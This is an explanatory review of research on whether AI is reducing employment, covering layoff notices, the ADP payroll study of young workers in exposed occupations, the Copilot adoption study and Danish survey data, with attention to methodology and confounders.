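The US Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers to notify workers and the state before a mass layoff. In March 2025 New York's labour department added a checkbox to its WARN form for employers to report whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoff. Employers that tick it must name the technology.

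Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* found that New York received more than 750 layoff notices from 162 employers in almost a year, covering nearly 28,300 workers, and that no employer ticked the box for AI-related layoffs. HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) reported that Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were among the employers that filed. All three have talked publicly about adopting AI. The count was still zero in May 2026, and *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reported no change in December.

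In their notices, New York employers attributed none of 750 layoffs to AI. Across the US, employers attributed 4.7% of the cuts in Challenger's count to AI in the first eleven months of 2025. At that rate, New York employers would have attributed the layoffs of about 1,300 workers to AI. The two groups of employers differ, and a few large announcements could explain the national rate, but it is hard to believe that AI contributed to none of the 750 layoffs in a state full of banks, media companies and technology offices.

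Part of the problem is that the form is unclear. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) explains that the state never amended the law to match the new question, so employers may wonder whether they have to answer it. They also have no definition of automation and can't tell whether the state is asking about a contributing factor or the only cause. Employers who are unsure are likely to leave the box empty. Before the form changed, Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) had identified employers' reluctance as an obstacle to the policy.

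Employers can reduce staff because of AI without filing a notice, as when a bank leaves vacancies open because a chatbot handles more of the queries. The empty boxes therefore do not show that the announcements elsewhere are all spin. New York's legislature has since passed a bill that would make employers report each year how many jobs they cut or chose not to refill because of AI. The bill was awaiting the governor's signature in late August 2026, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). California will require notice of AI-related mass layoffs from July 2027.

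### Cutting jobs before AI can do the work

Many layoffs fall between AI-washing and real replacement, because executives sincerely expect AI to take over the work but cut the jobs before it has. Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries and published the results in Harvard Business Review in early 2026. Human Resources Director's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* reports that 60% of the organisations had reduced headcount in anticipation of AI. *Expected AI gains prompt hiring freezes before returns are proven* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that only 2% had made large cuts tied to AI they had already put to use.

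The Return on AI Institute, which produced the study, advertised this as a factor of thirty in *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (2026). The factor seems to come from dividing 60%, which covers cuts of any size, by 2%, which covers only large cuts. If a third of the anticipatory cuts were large, comparing only large cuts would give a factor of ten, which is still a big gap. The 60% is also doubtful, because Bacudo attaches nearly the same figure to firms that had "reduced or frozen hiring", a much milder step than a layoff.

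Other surveys find far fewer cuts. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, only 14% of respondents said that AI had reduced their organisation's headcount over the previous year, and two thirds reported little or no change (*AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 2026). When the New York Fed surveyed firms in and around New York in August 2025, very few reported layoffs caused by AI, and retraining was more common, according to the bank's research blog, Liberty Street Economics. The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference. An executive who cut staff for several reasons, including hopes for AI, could truthfully answer yes to Davenport and Srinivasan's question and no to the Fed's.

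McKinsey's figures also show that executives overestimated how often AI would reduce headcount. In 2025, 32% expected a reduction within a year, but less than half that share reported one a year later. Now 39% expect cuts in the coming year. If they are overestimating by the same proportion, about 17% will make cuts, though AI agents have improved so much since 2025 that last year's error may be a poor guide.

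Productivity gains would be the natural justification for cutting jobs early, but the evidence for them is mixed. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, a survey of nearly 750 corporate executives, found gains in labour productivity, largest in finance and high-skill services, which the executives expected to grow in 2026. But John Graham, a finance professor at Duke University, said in Fortune (2026) that the gains executives see are more hoped for than real, because they were not yet showing up in revenue. An article by Ma (2026) is headlined *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity*. A Gartner survey of 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue found that 80% had reduced their workforce, with no correlation between the cuts and higher returns (Angelo, 2026). If AI were already doing the work of the people who left, the companies that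 cut jobs should eventually be earning more from it.

Acting early has some advantages. A company that expects to need fewer people in two years does not help its staff by hiring more now, and a plan spread over several years, like Procter & Gamble's, leaves time for retraining and ordinary departures. These arguments support slower hiring much more strongly than sudden layoffs, which are expensive to undo if the forecast turns out wrong.

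Many employers that attributed layoffs to AI have had to rehire for some of the roles they cut. In a survey by Careerminds, nearly a third of employers had rehired for between 25% and 50% of those roles, and another 35.6% for more than half, Human Resources Director reported. In *AI Transformation Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles*, the consultant Faisal Hoque cites figures showing that 55% of human resources leaders said their layoffs had not been worthwhile because AI needed more human oversight than expected, and nearly a quarter admitted that nobody had tested the business case first. Careerminds sells outplacement and Hoque sells advice on AI, so neither is neutral. Employers that rehire may also hire different people or offer worse terms. Klarna's new agents, for instance, worked flexible hours instead of regular shifts.

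### Testing an employer's claim

An outsider can check a claim that AI caused a layoff by asking which tasks the AI now does, since when, and whether output held up afterwards. Many claims fail on the first question, which calls for a specific task, such as answering password questions in the support chat, rather than a goal like "becoming an AI-first company". Magrini advises employers to define the problem that AI should solve and measure the result against the status quo. Human Resources Director wrote in October that a plan that doesn't specify the work it changes looks a lot like cost cutting.

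Comparing the dates of a layoff and of the AI tool's introduction helps to show whether the tool replaced workers or the employer only expected it to. If the tool arrives after the layoff, or is still a pilot, the employer has cut jobs based on a forecast. Salesforce's agents had been in use for months before Benioff described the smaller support team. Procter & Gamble's plan can't be judged this way yet, because most of its cuts haven't happened.

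Output is the hardest part for outsiders to check. Useful figures include the number of cases handled per week before and after, the share that AI completes without a person, and how many customers come back with the same problem. Overtime and contractor hours are also useful, because a team can keep up its numbers for a few months by working longer. An employer can also lay off staff in one country, hire in a cheaper one and credit AI. At Commonwealth Bank, overtime showed within weeks that AI had not made up for the job cuts. Klarna published good figures for its chatbot's first month, but its chief executive did not admit that quality had dropped until 15 months later.

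## Employment in the occupations most exposed to AI

Economists have used payroll records and government surveys to look for AI's effect in the occupations where it could do most of the work. Unlike layoff announcements, payroll records also reflect the jobs that employers leave unfilled.

### Scoring occupations

Researchers score each occupation by its exposure to AI, then compare how employment in high-scoring and low-scoring occupations changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If AI is reducing demand for workers, employment should grow more slowly, or fall more, in the high-scoring occupations.

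One common set of scores comes from Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who had OpenAI's GPT-4 model rate the tasks that a US government database lists for each occupation. Meng and Chen (2026) explain in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* that a task counts in full if the model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if the model would need extra software to do so. An occupation with ten equally important tasks would score (3 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 10 = 0.5 if the model could do this alone for three tasks and would need extra software for another four.

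These ratings predate capable AI agents. Other scores are based on what people use AI for. The Anthropic Economic Index, for example, counts conversations with Anthropic's Claude models that involve each occupation's tasks, and sorts them by whether the AI automates the task or complements the person doing it.

A major limitation of this method is that it does not measure whether an employer has adopted AI or what any manager decided. A bank that bans chatbots and a bank that uses an AI agent to answer enquiries look the same in the data if they employ the same mix of occupations. A gap between exposed and less exposed occupations could therefore come from anything else that affects office work differently from construction or nursing. Studies with data on which firms adopted AI avoid part of this problem.

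### The payroll study

The best-known study of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The three Stanford researchers first published it in August 2025 and revised it a year later. They use records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms employing more than 26 million US workers. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month.

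Total employment in the panel rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4%. That is a mild slowdown at most, and the researchers found no evidence of job losses across the economy. Each fifth contains the same number of occupations, but the number of workers varies widely. On the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly dashboard, which tracks a similar sample, the most exposed fifth held 38.3% of employment in November 2022 and the least exposed held 6.4%.

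Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. The study's headline figure is the resulting 19% shortfall in the exposed group, compared with what its employment would have been had it kept pace with the less exposed occupations (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The same calculation with data to July 2025 gave 15%.

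Almost half of the 19% is growth that did not happen rather than jobs lost, and attributing all of it to AI assumes that exposed occupations would otherwise have grown as fast as the rest. Total employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%, because gains in other occupations offset most of the fall in the two most exposed fifths, which held about 57% of this age group's jobs. Employment in every older age group grew, by as much as 11% for workers aged 35 to 40.

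Employment of 35–49-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths of occupations rose by about 10%. If customers simply wanted less software or bookkeeping, employers would probably have needed fewer experienced workers too. The dashboard shows the same split by age within single occupations. Employment of young software developers and customer service representatives fell, while employment of their older colleagues grew. Age made little difference among stock clerks, who do little work that AI can do, and among home health aides employment grew most for the youngest group.

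### Fewer hires

The fall in employment among young workers came mainly from reduced hiring. Since 2022, their separation rates have dropped at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. If employers had been dismissing young staff to replace them with AI, separations should have risen in the most exposed occupations.

Hiring strongly affects the number of young workers a firm employs because they soon age out of the group. If a firm has 100 developers aged 22 to 25, spread evenly across the four ages, 25 of them turn 26 each year. The firm must hire 25 young people a year to keep the group at 100, even if nobody leaves. If it hires 22 a year instead, the group shrinks to 88 within four years, roughly the fall in the ADP records, without anyone losing a job.

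The decline is also concentrated in occupations where AI is used to automate work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the Anthropic Economic Index to measure automating and complementary uses of AI in each occupation. For 22–25-year-olds, an increase of one standard deviation in automating use was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower. This difference shrank steadily with age, to less than one point for workers over 50. Complementary use was associated with small employment gains for workers over 40 and had no clear relationship with young workers' employment.

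This is the study's best evidence on how AI might cause the decline, because few other explanations would link it specifically to automating use. But the index covers only one company's products, and a conversation with Claude about a task may come from a student or a hobbyist rather than someone working in the occupation. Meng and Chen compared automating and complementary occupations in a government survey and found a result in the same direction, but it was too imprecise to add much evidence.

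The researchers suggest that AI can replace codified knowledge, which is taught in textbooks and written procedures, more easily than tacit knowledge, which is learned on the job. Recent graduates have plenty of codified knowledge but little tacit knowledge. The idea is plausible, but the link between codified knowledge and slower hiring is no longer statistically significant among occupations with similar shares of graduates.

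Employers have adjusted by hiring fewer people rather than by paying less. Changes in base salary differ little by age or exposure to AI, though the records leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in the highly paid exposed jobs.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates make expansion more expensive, and when firms stop expanding, beginners are the first people they stop hiring. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and had reason to stop, as Block's history suggests. The move to remote work may also have made employers less willing to hire people who need close supervision.

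Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by adding controls, which means comparing occupations that are alike in some other respect. The table gives their estimates of how far employment growth for 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged behind growth in the least exposed fifth from November 2022 to June 2026. The estimates use a panel of firms going back to 2018. The ranges are 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

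| Occupations compared are alike in | Gap (percentage points) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (no controls) | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| amount of remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| share of college graduates | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| all three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates make almost no difference in this test, because occupations sensitive to them, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. However, the measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may understate how much the 2022 increases hurt software or finance. The timing is better evidence that interest rates don't explain the gap, which kept widening as rates stabilised and then fell.

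AI is a less convincing explanation for the start of the decline, because the gap was already opening in early 2023, when few employers can have been using generative AI enough to need fewer staff. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) makes a stricter comparison, between more and less exposed young workers in the same firm in the same month. This removes the effect of anything that applies to a whole firm, including general over-hiring. In this comparison, the decline became significant only in 2024, and the paper says earlier falls were probably due at least partly to other causes. By autumn 2025 the within-firm gap had reached about 16%.

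That within-firm estimate used to be the study's headline result. The August revision replaced it with the simple 19% ratio, which requires no modelling choices. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) explain in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that the within-firm results became more sensitive to how they set up the analysis after they improved their data. The results still point the same way. The 19% ratio is easier to reproduce, but it is weaker evidence about causes because it does not control for changes that affected each firm as a whole.

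Over-hiring by technology companies cannot be the main explanation, because leaving out computer occupations barely changed the estimate and leaving out technology firms made it only slightly smaller. These results also count against the theory that the cause was a 2022 tax change that made software development more expensive.

The evidence on remote work is more contested. Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring weakened considerably once they accounted for working from home. Brynjolfsson's team repeated that analysis as closely as they could on ADP records and still found that exposure predicted a falling share of young people among new hires. They attributed the disagreement to the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements. Remote work also cannot easily explain why the ADP pattern appears among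 jobs that people cannot do from home, where the more exposed occupations include bank tellers and receptionists.

### Education, earlier trends and the sample

Accounting for education weakens the result most. Among occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap is half as large, at about 9 points, and only marginally significant. In a panel of firms that goes back only to 2021, the gap is about 6 points and could easily be zero.

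Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, and exposed occupations may have lost jobs because they employ so many graduates. Or AI may harm graduates because it does what they learned at college, in which case controlling for education removes part of the effect the study is trying to measure. The researchers treat 9 and 18 points as the two ends of a range. Among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment still fell in the exposed ones while it grew in the least exposed, so the problem isn't limited to graduates.

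Employment in more and less exposed occupations was also diverging before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, peaking in mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points. About 13 of those points reversed the pandemic boom, which was over by November 2022, and the other 17 took relative employment below its 2018–2019 level. A return to pre-pandemic levels would not explain those 17 points. However, Frank and colleagues (2026) found that AI-exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT, which is a reason to doubt that ChatGPT caused the decline.

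The ADP panel is not representative of the US economy, since it includes few firms with fewer than ten employees and only firms that stayed with ADP throughout. If young people moved to small or new firms, their moves would appear in the panel as job losses. ADP job titles were missing for about 30% of workers, so the researchers filled in what they could from each person's other records.

A comparison of the panel with the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey, covered 2022 to 2024. The gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 points in the survey, and the survey figure could be zero. In professional, information and financial services the two sources agreed closely, at 23 and 21 points. Nearly all the disagreement came from education, health and public administration, where the survey showed employment of exposed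 young workers rising relative to that of less exposed ones. Recent changes to the survey's population weights explain part of the disagreement. The comparison supports a real decline in office industries, but it does not support applying the 19% figure to the whole economy.

Within the US, the decline was sharpest in the states where people use Claude most, at about 19% for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations. One would expect this if AI were responsible, but those states may well differ in other ways, such as how many technology firms they have.

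### Government records and earlier recessions

Meng and Chen looked for the same pattern in two public sources. The Quarterly Workforce Indicators are administrative records of employment, hires and separations by industry, and the Current Population Survey is a monthly household survey that also covers occupations. In each, they measured how young workers' employment changed in exposed jobs relative to other jobs, then subtracted the same measure for older workers.

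The administrative records showed a relative decline of about 16% by the end of 2025, close to the ADP result. The household survey showed a relative decline of about 12% between July 2025 and September 2026 and almost none before that, though its sample is too small to detect a modest gap reliably. In the survey, young people's employment in exposed occupations was flat, and the gap arose because employment grew for everyone else. Giving each combination of occupation, state and month equal weight shrank the survey's gap to about 2%, which could easily be chance. The decline in the administrative records remained after the same change.

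One study found that separations accounted for about four fifths of the net decline in employment when it counted every hire and departure. When it left out people who started and left within the same quarter, hiring accounted for about three fifths. Both calculations are correct. They differ because a temp who starts in January and leaves in February adds one hire and one separation but doesn't change employment at the end of March. The claim that young people are losing out through hiring therefore depends partly on which hires and departures a study counts.

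Meng and Chen also applied the same exposure scores to the years around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, long before generative AI, and found relative declines in young workers' employment of about 15% and 18%. Young workers in exposed industries seem to suffer whenever employers become cautious. In both earlier episodes, however, employment in these industries also fell for older workers, whereas this time it appears to have risen slightly. That pattern fits AI better than an ordinary downturn, but the rise is too small to distinguish from zero, and Meng and Chen conclude that they cannot attribute the recent decline to AI. They also could not rule out interest rates as a cause, because their measure of them worked poorly.

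Meng and Chen also shuffled the exposure scores among industries in the same broad sector. About one shuffle in eight produced a gap at least as large as the real one, so much of the pattern may be common to whole sectors such as finance. The decline was also larger where union membership was above the median. Agreements that protect existing staff might shift the adjustment onto newcomers, but Meng and Chen made this comparison after seeing their main results and don't claim that bargaining caused the larger decline.

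### Why the overall job mix looks stable

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, follows the whole labour market instead of young workers. It measures how quickly the mix of occupations is changing, reasoning that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would work in the jobs most at risk. Its first results, described in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch and showed broad stability. According to *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it* (Rogelberg, February 2026), the Lab's later report reached the same conclusion. The mix had changed since 2022, but not unusually fast, and people from highly exposed jobs were not staying unemployed for longer.

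The Yale and Stanford findings can both be true, although many people quote them against each other. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the Stanford dashboard's sample, and a little over half of those jobs were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. A 19% shortfall in those exposed jobs amounts to less than 1% of all employment, which would hardly show in a measure of the national job mix. The Lab's unemployment measure depends on a person's previous job, so it would also miss graduates who have never had one.

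Martha Gimbel, the Lab's executive director, blames the weak job market on the end of the pandemic hiring surge, higher interest rates and uncertainty about policy. She expects the next recession to be the real test, because it would give employers a strong reason to adopt AI quickly. The Lab found that, by early 2026, AI had not caused the mass displacement that some executives had predicted. Its findings are much weaker evidence of what has happened since, as AI agents have improved and spread.

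### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, reported a much larger shortfall. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* estimates that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The researchers say that employers never hired the missing workers in the first place.

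The fall of 700,000 jobs is a count, but the 1.5 million figure depends on a forecast. It is the gap between about 31.9 million actual jobs and the 33.4 million there would be if employment had stayed on its 2005–2019 path. Over roughly seven years, that gap amounts to annual growth about two thirds of a percentage point lower than before. The researchers acknowledge that interest rates and the end of pandemic over-hiring could explain some of the gap. An ageing workforce might too.

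National white-collar employment has fallen by about 2% since April 2023, whereas employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4% in the ADP panel. The two figures cover different periods and define the jobs differently. But the panel also leaves out firms that closed, and its total employment grew faster than in the national statistics, so it may overstate employment growth in exposed occupations, even if it exaggerates how far young workers have fallen behind.

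*AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US, a group set up to help workers through an AI transition, started with more than $500 million for new kinds of education and training. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. Because of its purpose, the group is likely to look for evidence of that transition, although its partners that sell AI might prefer a lower estimate of the effect on jobs.

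The report's figures on job advertisements are more modest than its headline. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021. If that average were 20%, the share would have fallen to between 18.4% and 19.4%. Across the broader economy the share hardly changed, so junior and senior postings must have risen or fallen by similar proportions. Even if the share stays constant, a cut in hiring can hurt beginners most. When a firm halves all its hiring, its experienced staff keep their jobs, while half of the newcomers it would have hired have to look elsewhere for work and training.

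## Hiring and headcount in firms that adopt AI

Payroll records show that young workers' employment has weakened in occupations exposed to AI, but they don't show whether those workers' employers use it. Some economists therefore compare firms that have adopted AI with firms that have not. Some of these studies find that adopters hire fewer junior workers, some find no effect, and others find that adopters grow faster. Much of the disagreement arises because early adopters differ from other firms.

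### Adopters were different before they adopted

Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, followed 5,414 large companies that could buy GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types and answers questions about a company's software. By June 2025, 3,368 had bought it. In September 2022, before the business version went on sale, these buyers averaged 10,754 staff and the other 2,046 companies averaged 4,218. The buyers had also grown faster, by 10.5% in a year compared with 5.4% for the others.

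Because firms choose whether to adopt AI, comparing hiring at adopters and other firms runs into a problem economists call selection. Early adopters are bigger and growing faster, so a later difference in hiring may have nothing to do with AI.

Firms that adopt AI may already differ from those that don't, which can bias estimates of its effect on jobs in either direction. Raymond and Dillon compared future Copilot buyers with other firms before and after ChatGPT's release. Hiring of technical workers (people who build, test, secure or support software) fell by about 10% at the buyers relative to the other firms, but their technical headcount rose by about 7%. The buyers had recruited unusually heavily in 2021, which raised their headcount, and their hiring then fell back towards that of the other firms. Without that history, the fall in hiring could be mistaken for evidence that AI reduces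 jobs, or the rise in headcount for evidence that it creates them.

The wider market was also turning. Technical hiring in the sample began to fall in March 2022, ten months before companies could buy Copilot.

### An experiment hidden in software contracts

Firms that want AI may hire differently from other firms anyway, so researchers who want to isolate AI's effect need something that makes some firms adopt earlier for reasons unrelated to hiring. Raymond and Dillon used the timing of firms' contract reviews with GitHub, which happen about once a year. All 5,414 firms already paid for GitHub's main product, a non-AI platform for storing and reviewing code. Each review brings together the lawyers, security staff and buyers who must approve any new software, so a firm that buys Copilot at another time has to assemble them specially.

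GitHub launched the company version of Copilot in January 2023. Raymond and Dillon took each firm's next review date from GitHub's December 2022 records, so no firm could have picked its date with Copilot in mind. A firm with a review in February 2023 had an easy opportunity to buy Copilot nine months earlier than a firm with a review in November, mostly because of when each first signed up with GitHub.

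The reviews increased Copilot purchases. Among firms without Copilot, about 4% bought it in each month before their review, and the rate jumped in the month of the review. A year later, reviewed firms were 19.3 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for a review.

The review dates were not perfectly random. Firms with early reviews were similar to the others in hiring, growth and industry, but they were larger, because GitHub's sales staff pursue the biggest accounts early in the year. Allowing for separate hiring trends among small, medium and large firms barely changed the results.

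### From the effect of a review to the effect of Copilot

The comparison uses difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels. Suppose monthly hiring falls from 100 to 83 at firms that have had their review and from 100 to 90 at firms still waiting. The fall to 90 reflects interest rates and everything else that affected firms in general. Hiring at the reviewed firms ended up about 8% below that, and this gap is the estimated effect of the review. The estimate is right only if hiring would have changed by the same percentage in both groups without a review.

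A year after the review, the gap in monthly technical hires was 7.6%. This is the effect of a review, which is smaller than the effect of Copilot because the review changed the decision of only about one firm in five. Many firms would have bought Copilot anyway, and others still did not want it after their review. If the firms that changed their decision account for the whole gap, their hiring must have fallen by much more than 7.6%. Dividing the gap by the share of firms that changed their decision gives the effect on those firms, known as a Wald ratio.

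Raymond and Dillon estimate that Copilot cut quarterly technical hiring by 29% at these firms, so a firm that would have made about 55 technical hires a quarter would make about 39. The estimate comes from quarterly data, in which the gap is −0.073 in logarithms and the review raised adoption by 21.5 points: −0.073 ÷ 0.215 ≈ −0.34, or 29% fewer hires. The two figures they give most prominence, a 7.6% gap and a rise in adoption of about 20 points, are monthly and imply a larger fall. Simple division gives 38%. Raymond and Dillon use logarithms, which treat large percentage changes more consistently, and the monthly result is then −0.079 ÷ 0.193 ≈ −0.41, or 34% fewer hires.

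The table gives the quarterly results one year after the review, converted from logarithms into percentages.

| Outcome | All reviewed firms | Firms that adopted because of the review | 95% range for those firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical hires | −7% | −29% | −61% to +9% |
| Junior software engineers hired | −10% | −40% | −72% to +1% |
| Experienced software engineers hired | −3% | −15% | −56% to +64% |
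| Systems and infrastructure engineers hired | +5% | +24% | −22% to +122% |
| Technical separations | +3% | +17% | −28% to +89% |

The ranges are wide because dividing by a fifth multiplies the uncertainty by about five. Even the 29% could be due to chance. The evidence that hiring fell at all is somewhat stronger than it appears from the table, because the monthly gap of 7.6% is statistically significant, though only barely. It is reasonable to believe that Copilot reduced technical hiring at these firms, but the exact figure is too uncertain to rely on.

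Raymond and Dillon also report no rise in separations. For reviewed firms as a group, the monthly data rule out an increase of more than about 12%. For firms that adopted AI because of the review, the data are consistent with an increase of up to 89%, so a rise in layoffs at some of them could have gone undetected.

Technical headcount was 1.6% lower a year after the review, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Changes in hiring take a long time to show up in headcount. The average firm had 823 technical workers and hired 17.7 a month, so a 7.6% reduction in hiring means about 16 fewer people over a year, or 2% of the technical staff. Raymond and Dillon calculate that the gap would take about two years to become detectable. Dividing the 1.6% by the rise in adoption, as for hiring, suggests that headcount fell by about 8% at the firms that adopted because of the review, though zero is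 again well within the margin of error.

### Which jobs firms stopped filling

Most of the reduction was among junior software engineers. To see why, Raymond and Dillon had an AI model read descriptions of technical jobs that began between 2018 and 2022 and estimate how much of each job consisted of writing, testing and debugging code. The average was 47% for software engineers and 5% for design engineers, who mostly work on hardware and products.

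Hiring declined in junior coding-heavy jobs, but neither coding-heavy jobs nor junior jobs as a whole lost more hires than other jobs. Junior hiring fell in all four of the most coding-heavy roles and rose in all four of the others, although most of these individual estimates are imprecise. Raymond and Dillon calculate that adopting Copilot reduced the share of junior technical recruits who start in coding-heavy roles from 72% to 52%.

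This is the study's strongest evidence that Copilot was the cause, because a general hiring freeze or a smaller IT budget would also have affected experienced engineers and juniors who write little code. Hiring of accountants, whom almost all the firms employ, did not fall after the reviews either.

Another of Raymond and Dillon's checks gives their finding only limited support. They moved every review date back a year, to before Copilot was on sale, and found no significant effect on hiring. But they followed firms for only two quarters after the shifted dates, and the real effect emerged mainly in the third and fourth quarters.

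Firms kept hiring experienced software engineers in similar numbers but became choosier. New recruits had, on average, 1.3 more years since their first degree and were 4.7 percentage points more likely to have a master's degree or doctorate. External recruitment fell by about 13%, but internal moves into these jobs did not. An engineer looking for a new employer could therefore find fewer openings even though the total number of posts filled had not changed. Firms did not appear to be moving the work to India, their main offshore location, though the estimates for India are very imprecise.

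A firm may decide not to hire juniors even if AI would make them much faster. Novices gained most from AI in the call-centre study, but a senior engineer with Copilot can do the small, well-defined jobs that used to go to a junior. The senior's other work, such as designing systems and taking responsibility for the result, is harder to hand over.

Dillon works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot, and Raymond has had a fellowship from Microsoft Research. Their access to GitHub's sales records made the study possible, and other researchers would presumably need the company's cooperation to repeat it. A seller of coding tools has little obvious reason to publicise a fall in junior hiring, although some customers may see a smaller wage bill as an advantage.

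Average technical hiring across the sample fell by 29% between 2022 and 2024, from 55.3 to 39.2 people a quarter. Raymond and Dillon attribute between 10% and 51% of this decline to Copilot. The low figure counts only the effect of the reviews, while the high one assumes that every adopter reacted as strongly as firms that bought Copilot because of a review. At least about half of the decline therefore has other causes, such as higher interest rates and the end of pandemic over-hiring. The 29% fall almost exactly matches the estimated effect of adopting Copilot, but this is a coincidence.

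### Denmark: widespread use and unchanged pay

A much broader study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software developers, accountants, customer support staff, journalists and teachers. Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, invited 115,000 people in late 2023 and again in late 2024, and about 25,000 answered each time. The study linked their answers to official monthly records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

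By then, 43% of the employers encouraged staff to use chatbots, according to their workers, and about 6% banned them. Similar firms often had different policies, which makes comparing them more useful.

Chatbot use varied widely with the employer's attitude. Where the employer did nothing, 41% of workers had tried a chatbot at work and 7% used one daily. Where the employer encouraged use, supplied a company chatbot and provided training, 93% had tried one and 28% used one daily, and 19% said that it saved them more than an hour a day. Employers may be more likely to encourage chatbots where they are useful, and Humlum and Vestergaard treat these comparisons as descriptive. Workers reported smaller benefits where employers provided training or a company chatbot without encouraging use, perhaps because some employers provided them mainly to prevent misuse.

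About 17% of chatbot users at employers that took initiative on AI had also taken on entirely new tasks because of it, compared with about 8% at employers that did not. Roughly a third of the new AI-related work was checking AI's output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Some of it fell to people who had never used a chatbot. One in ten of the teachers among them reported extra work, mostly monitoring and responding to their pupils' use of AI. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks.

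None of this showed up in pay or hours. Chatbot users whose employers encouraged them earned about 9% more than comparable workers who neither used chatbots nor were encouraged to, but the gap was the same before ChatGPT. Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes since November 2022 and found effects close to zero, ruling out any larger than 2%. The same was true for daily users and for people who said they saved more than an hour a day. In an earlier version of the paper (Humlum and Vestergaard 2025), they estimated average time savings of 3%, so at most part of the value of the saved time can have reached workers' pay.

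In Denmark, as in the US payroll data, the number of young workers in occupations exposed to AI has fallen. But it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others, and those workplaces did not change their hiring, their separations or the mix of people they recruited. Danish employers can hire and dismiss staff fairly easily, so strict employment law is unlikely to explain the lack of difference.

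One difference was that chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation, especially into IT support and office work, which require no licence. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. People often change jobs for better pay, so a comparison with other job changers would better show how much chatbots contributed. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots may help people enter unfamiliar occupations, or that newcomers may find chatbots especially helpful.

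### What a finding of no effect can hide

The Danish study found no effect on total staffing, but it could rule out only effects of 2% or more, and a plausible effect could have been smaller. Where employers only encouraged chatbot use, 76% of workers had used chatbots, against 41% where employers did nothing. If each extra user saved 3% of their time, the encouraging workplaces would have saved about 1% more of their total hours than the others (0.35 × 3%). Even if they had cut staff by that full amount, the total effect would have been below 2%. A cut borne entirely by young workers would have been easier to detect, and the study found no sign of one.

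Comparisons between occupations have a similar weakness. Generative AI saves US workers about 2% of their hours, so even if employers had cut employment by the full amount of time saved, it would be only about 2% lower than otherwise.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, asked whether studies that found no decline in employment could have detected one. They used a monthly household survey to repeat the Yale Budget Lab's comparison of occupations more and less exposed to AI. Workers report that an hour of AI use saves about 0.36 hours. If employers turned all of that saving into lost employment, employment would fall by about 0.36% for every 1% of working time spent with AI. Their estimates were compatible with any fall from zero to 0.39%, so they could not rule out full conversion. Neither could their repeat of another published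 comparison, which gave an upper limit of 0.45% where full conversion would have meant 0.35%.

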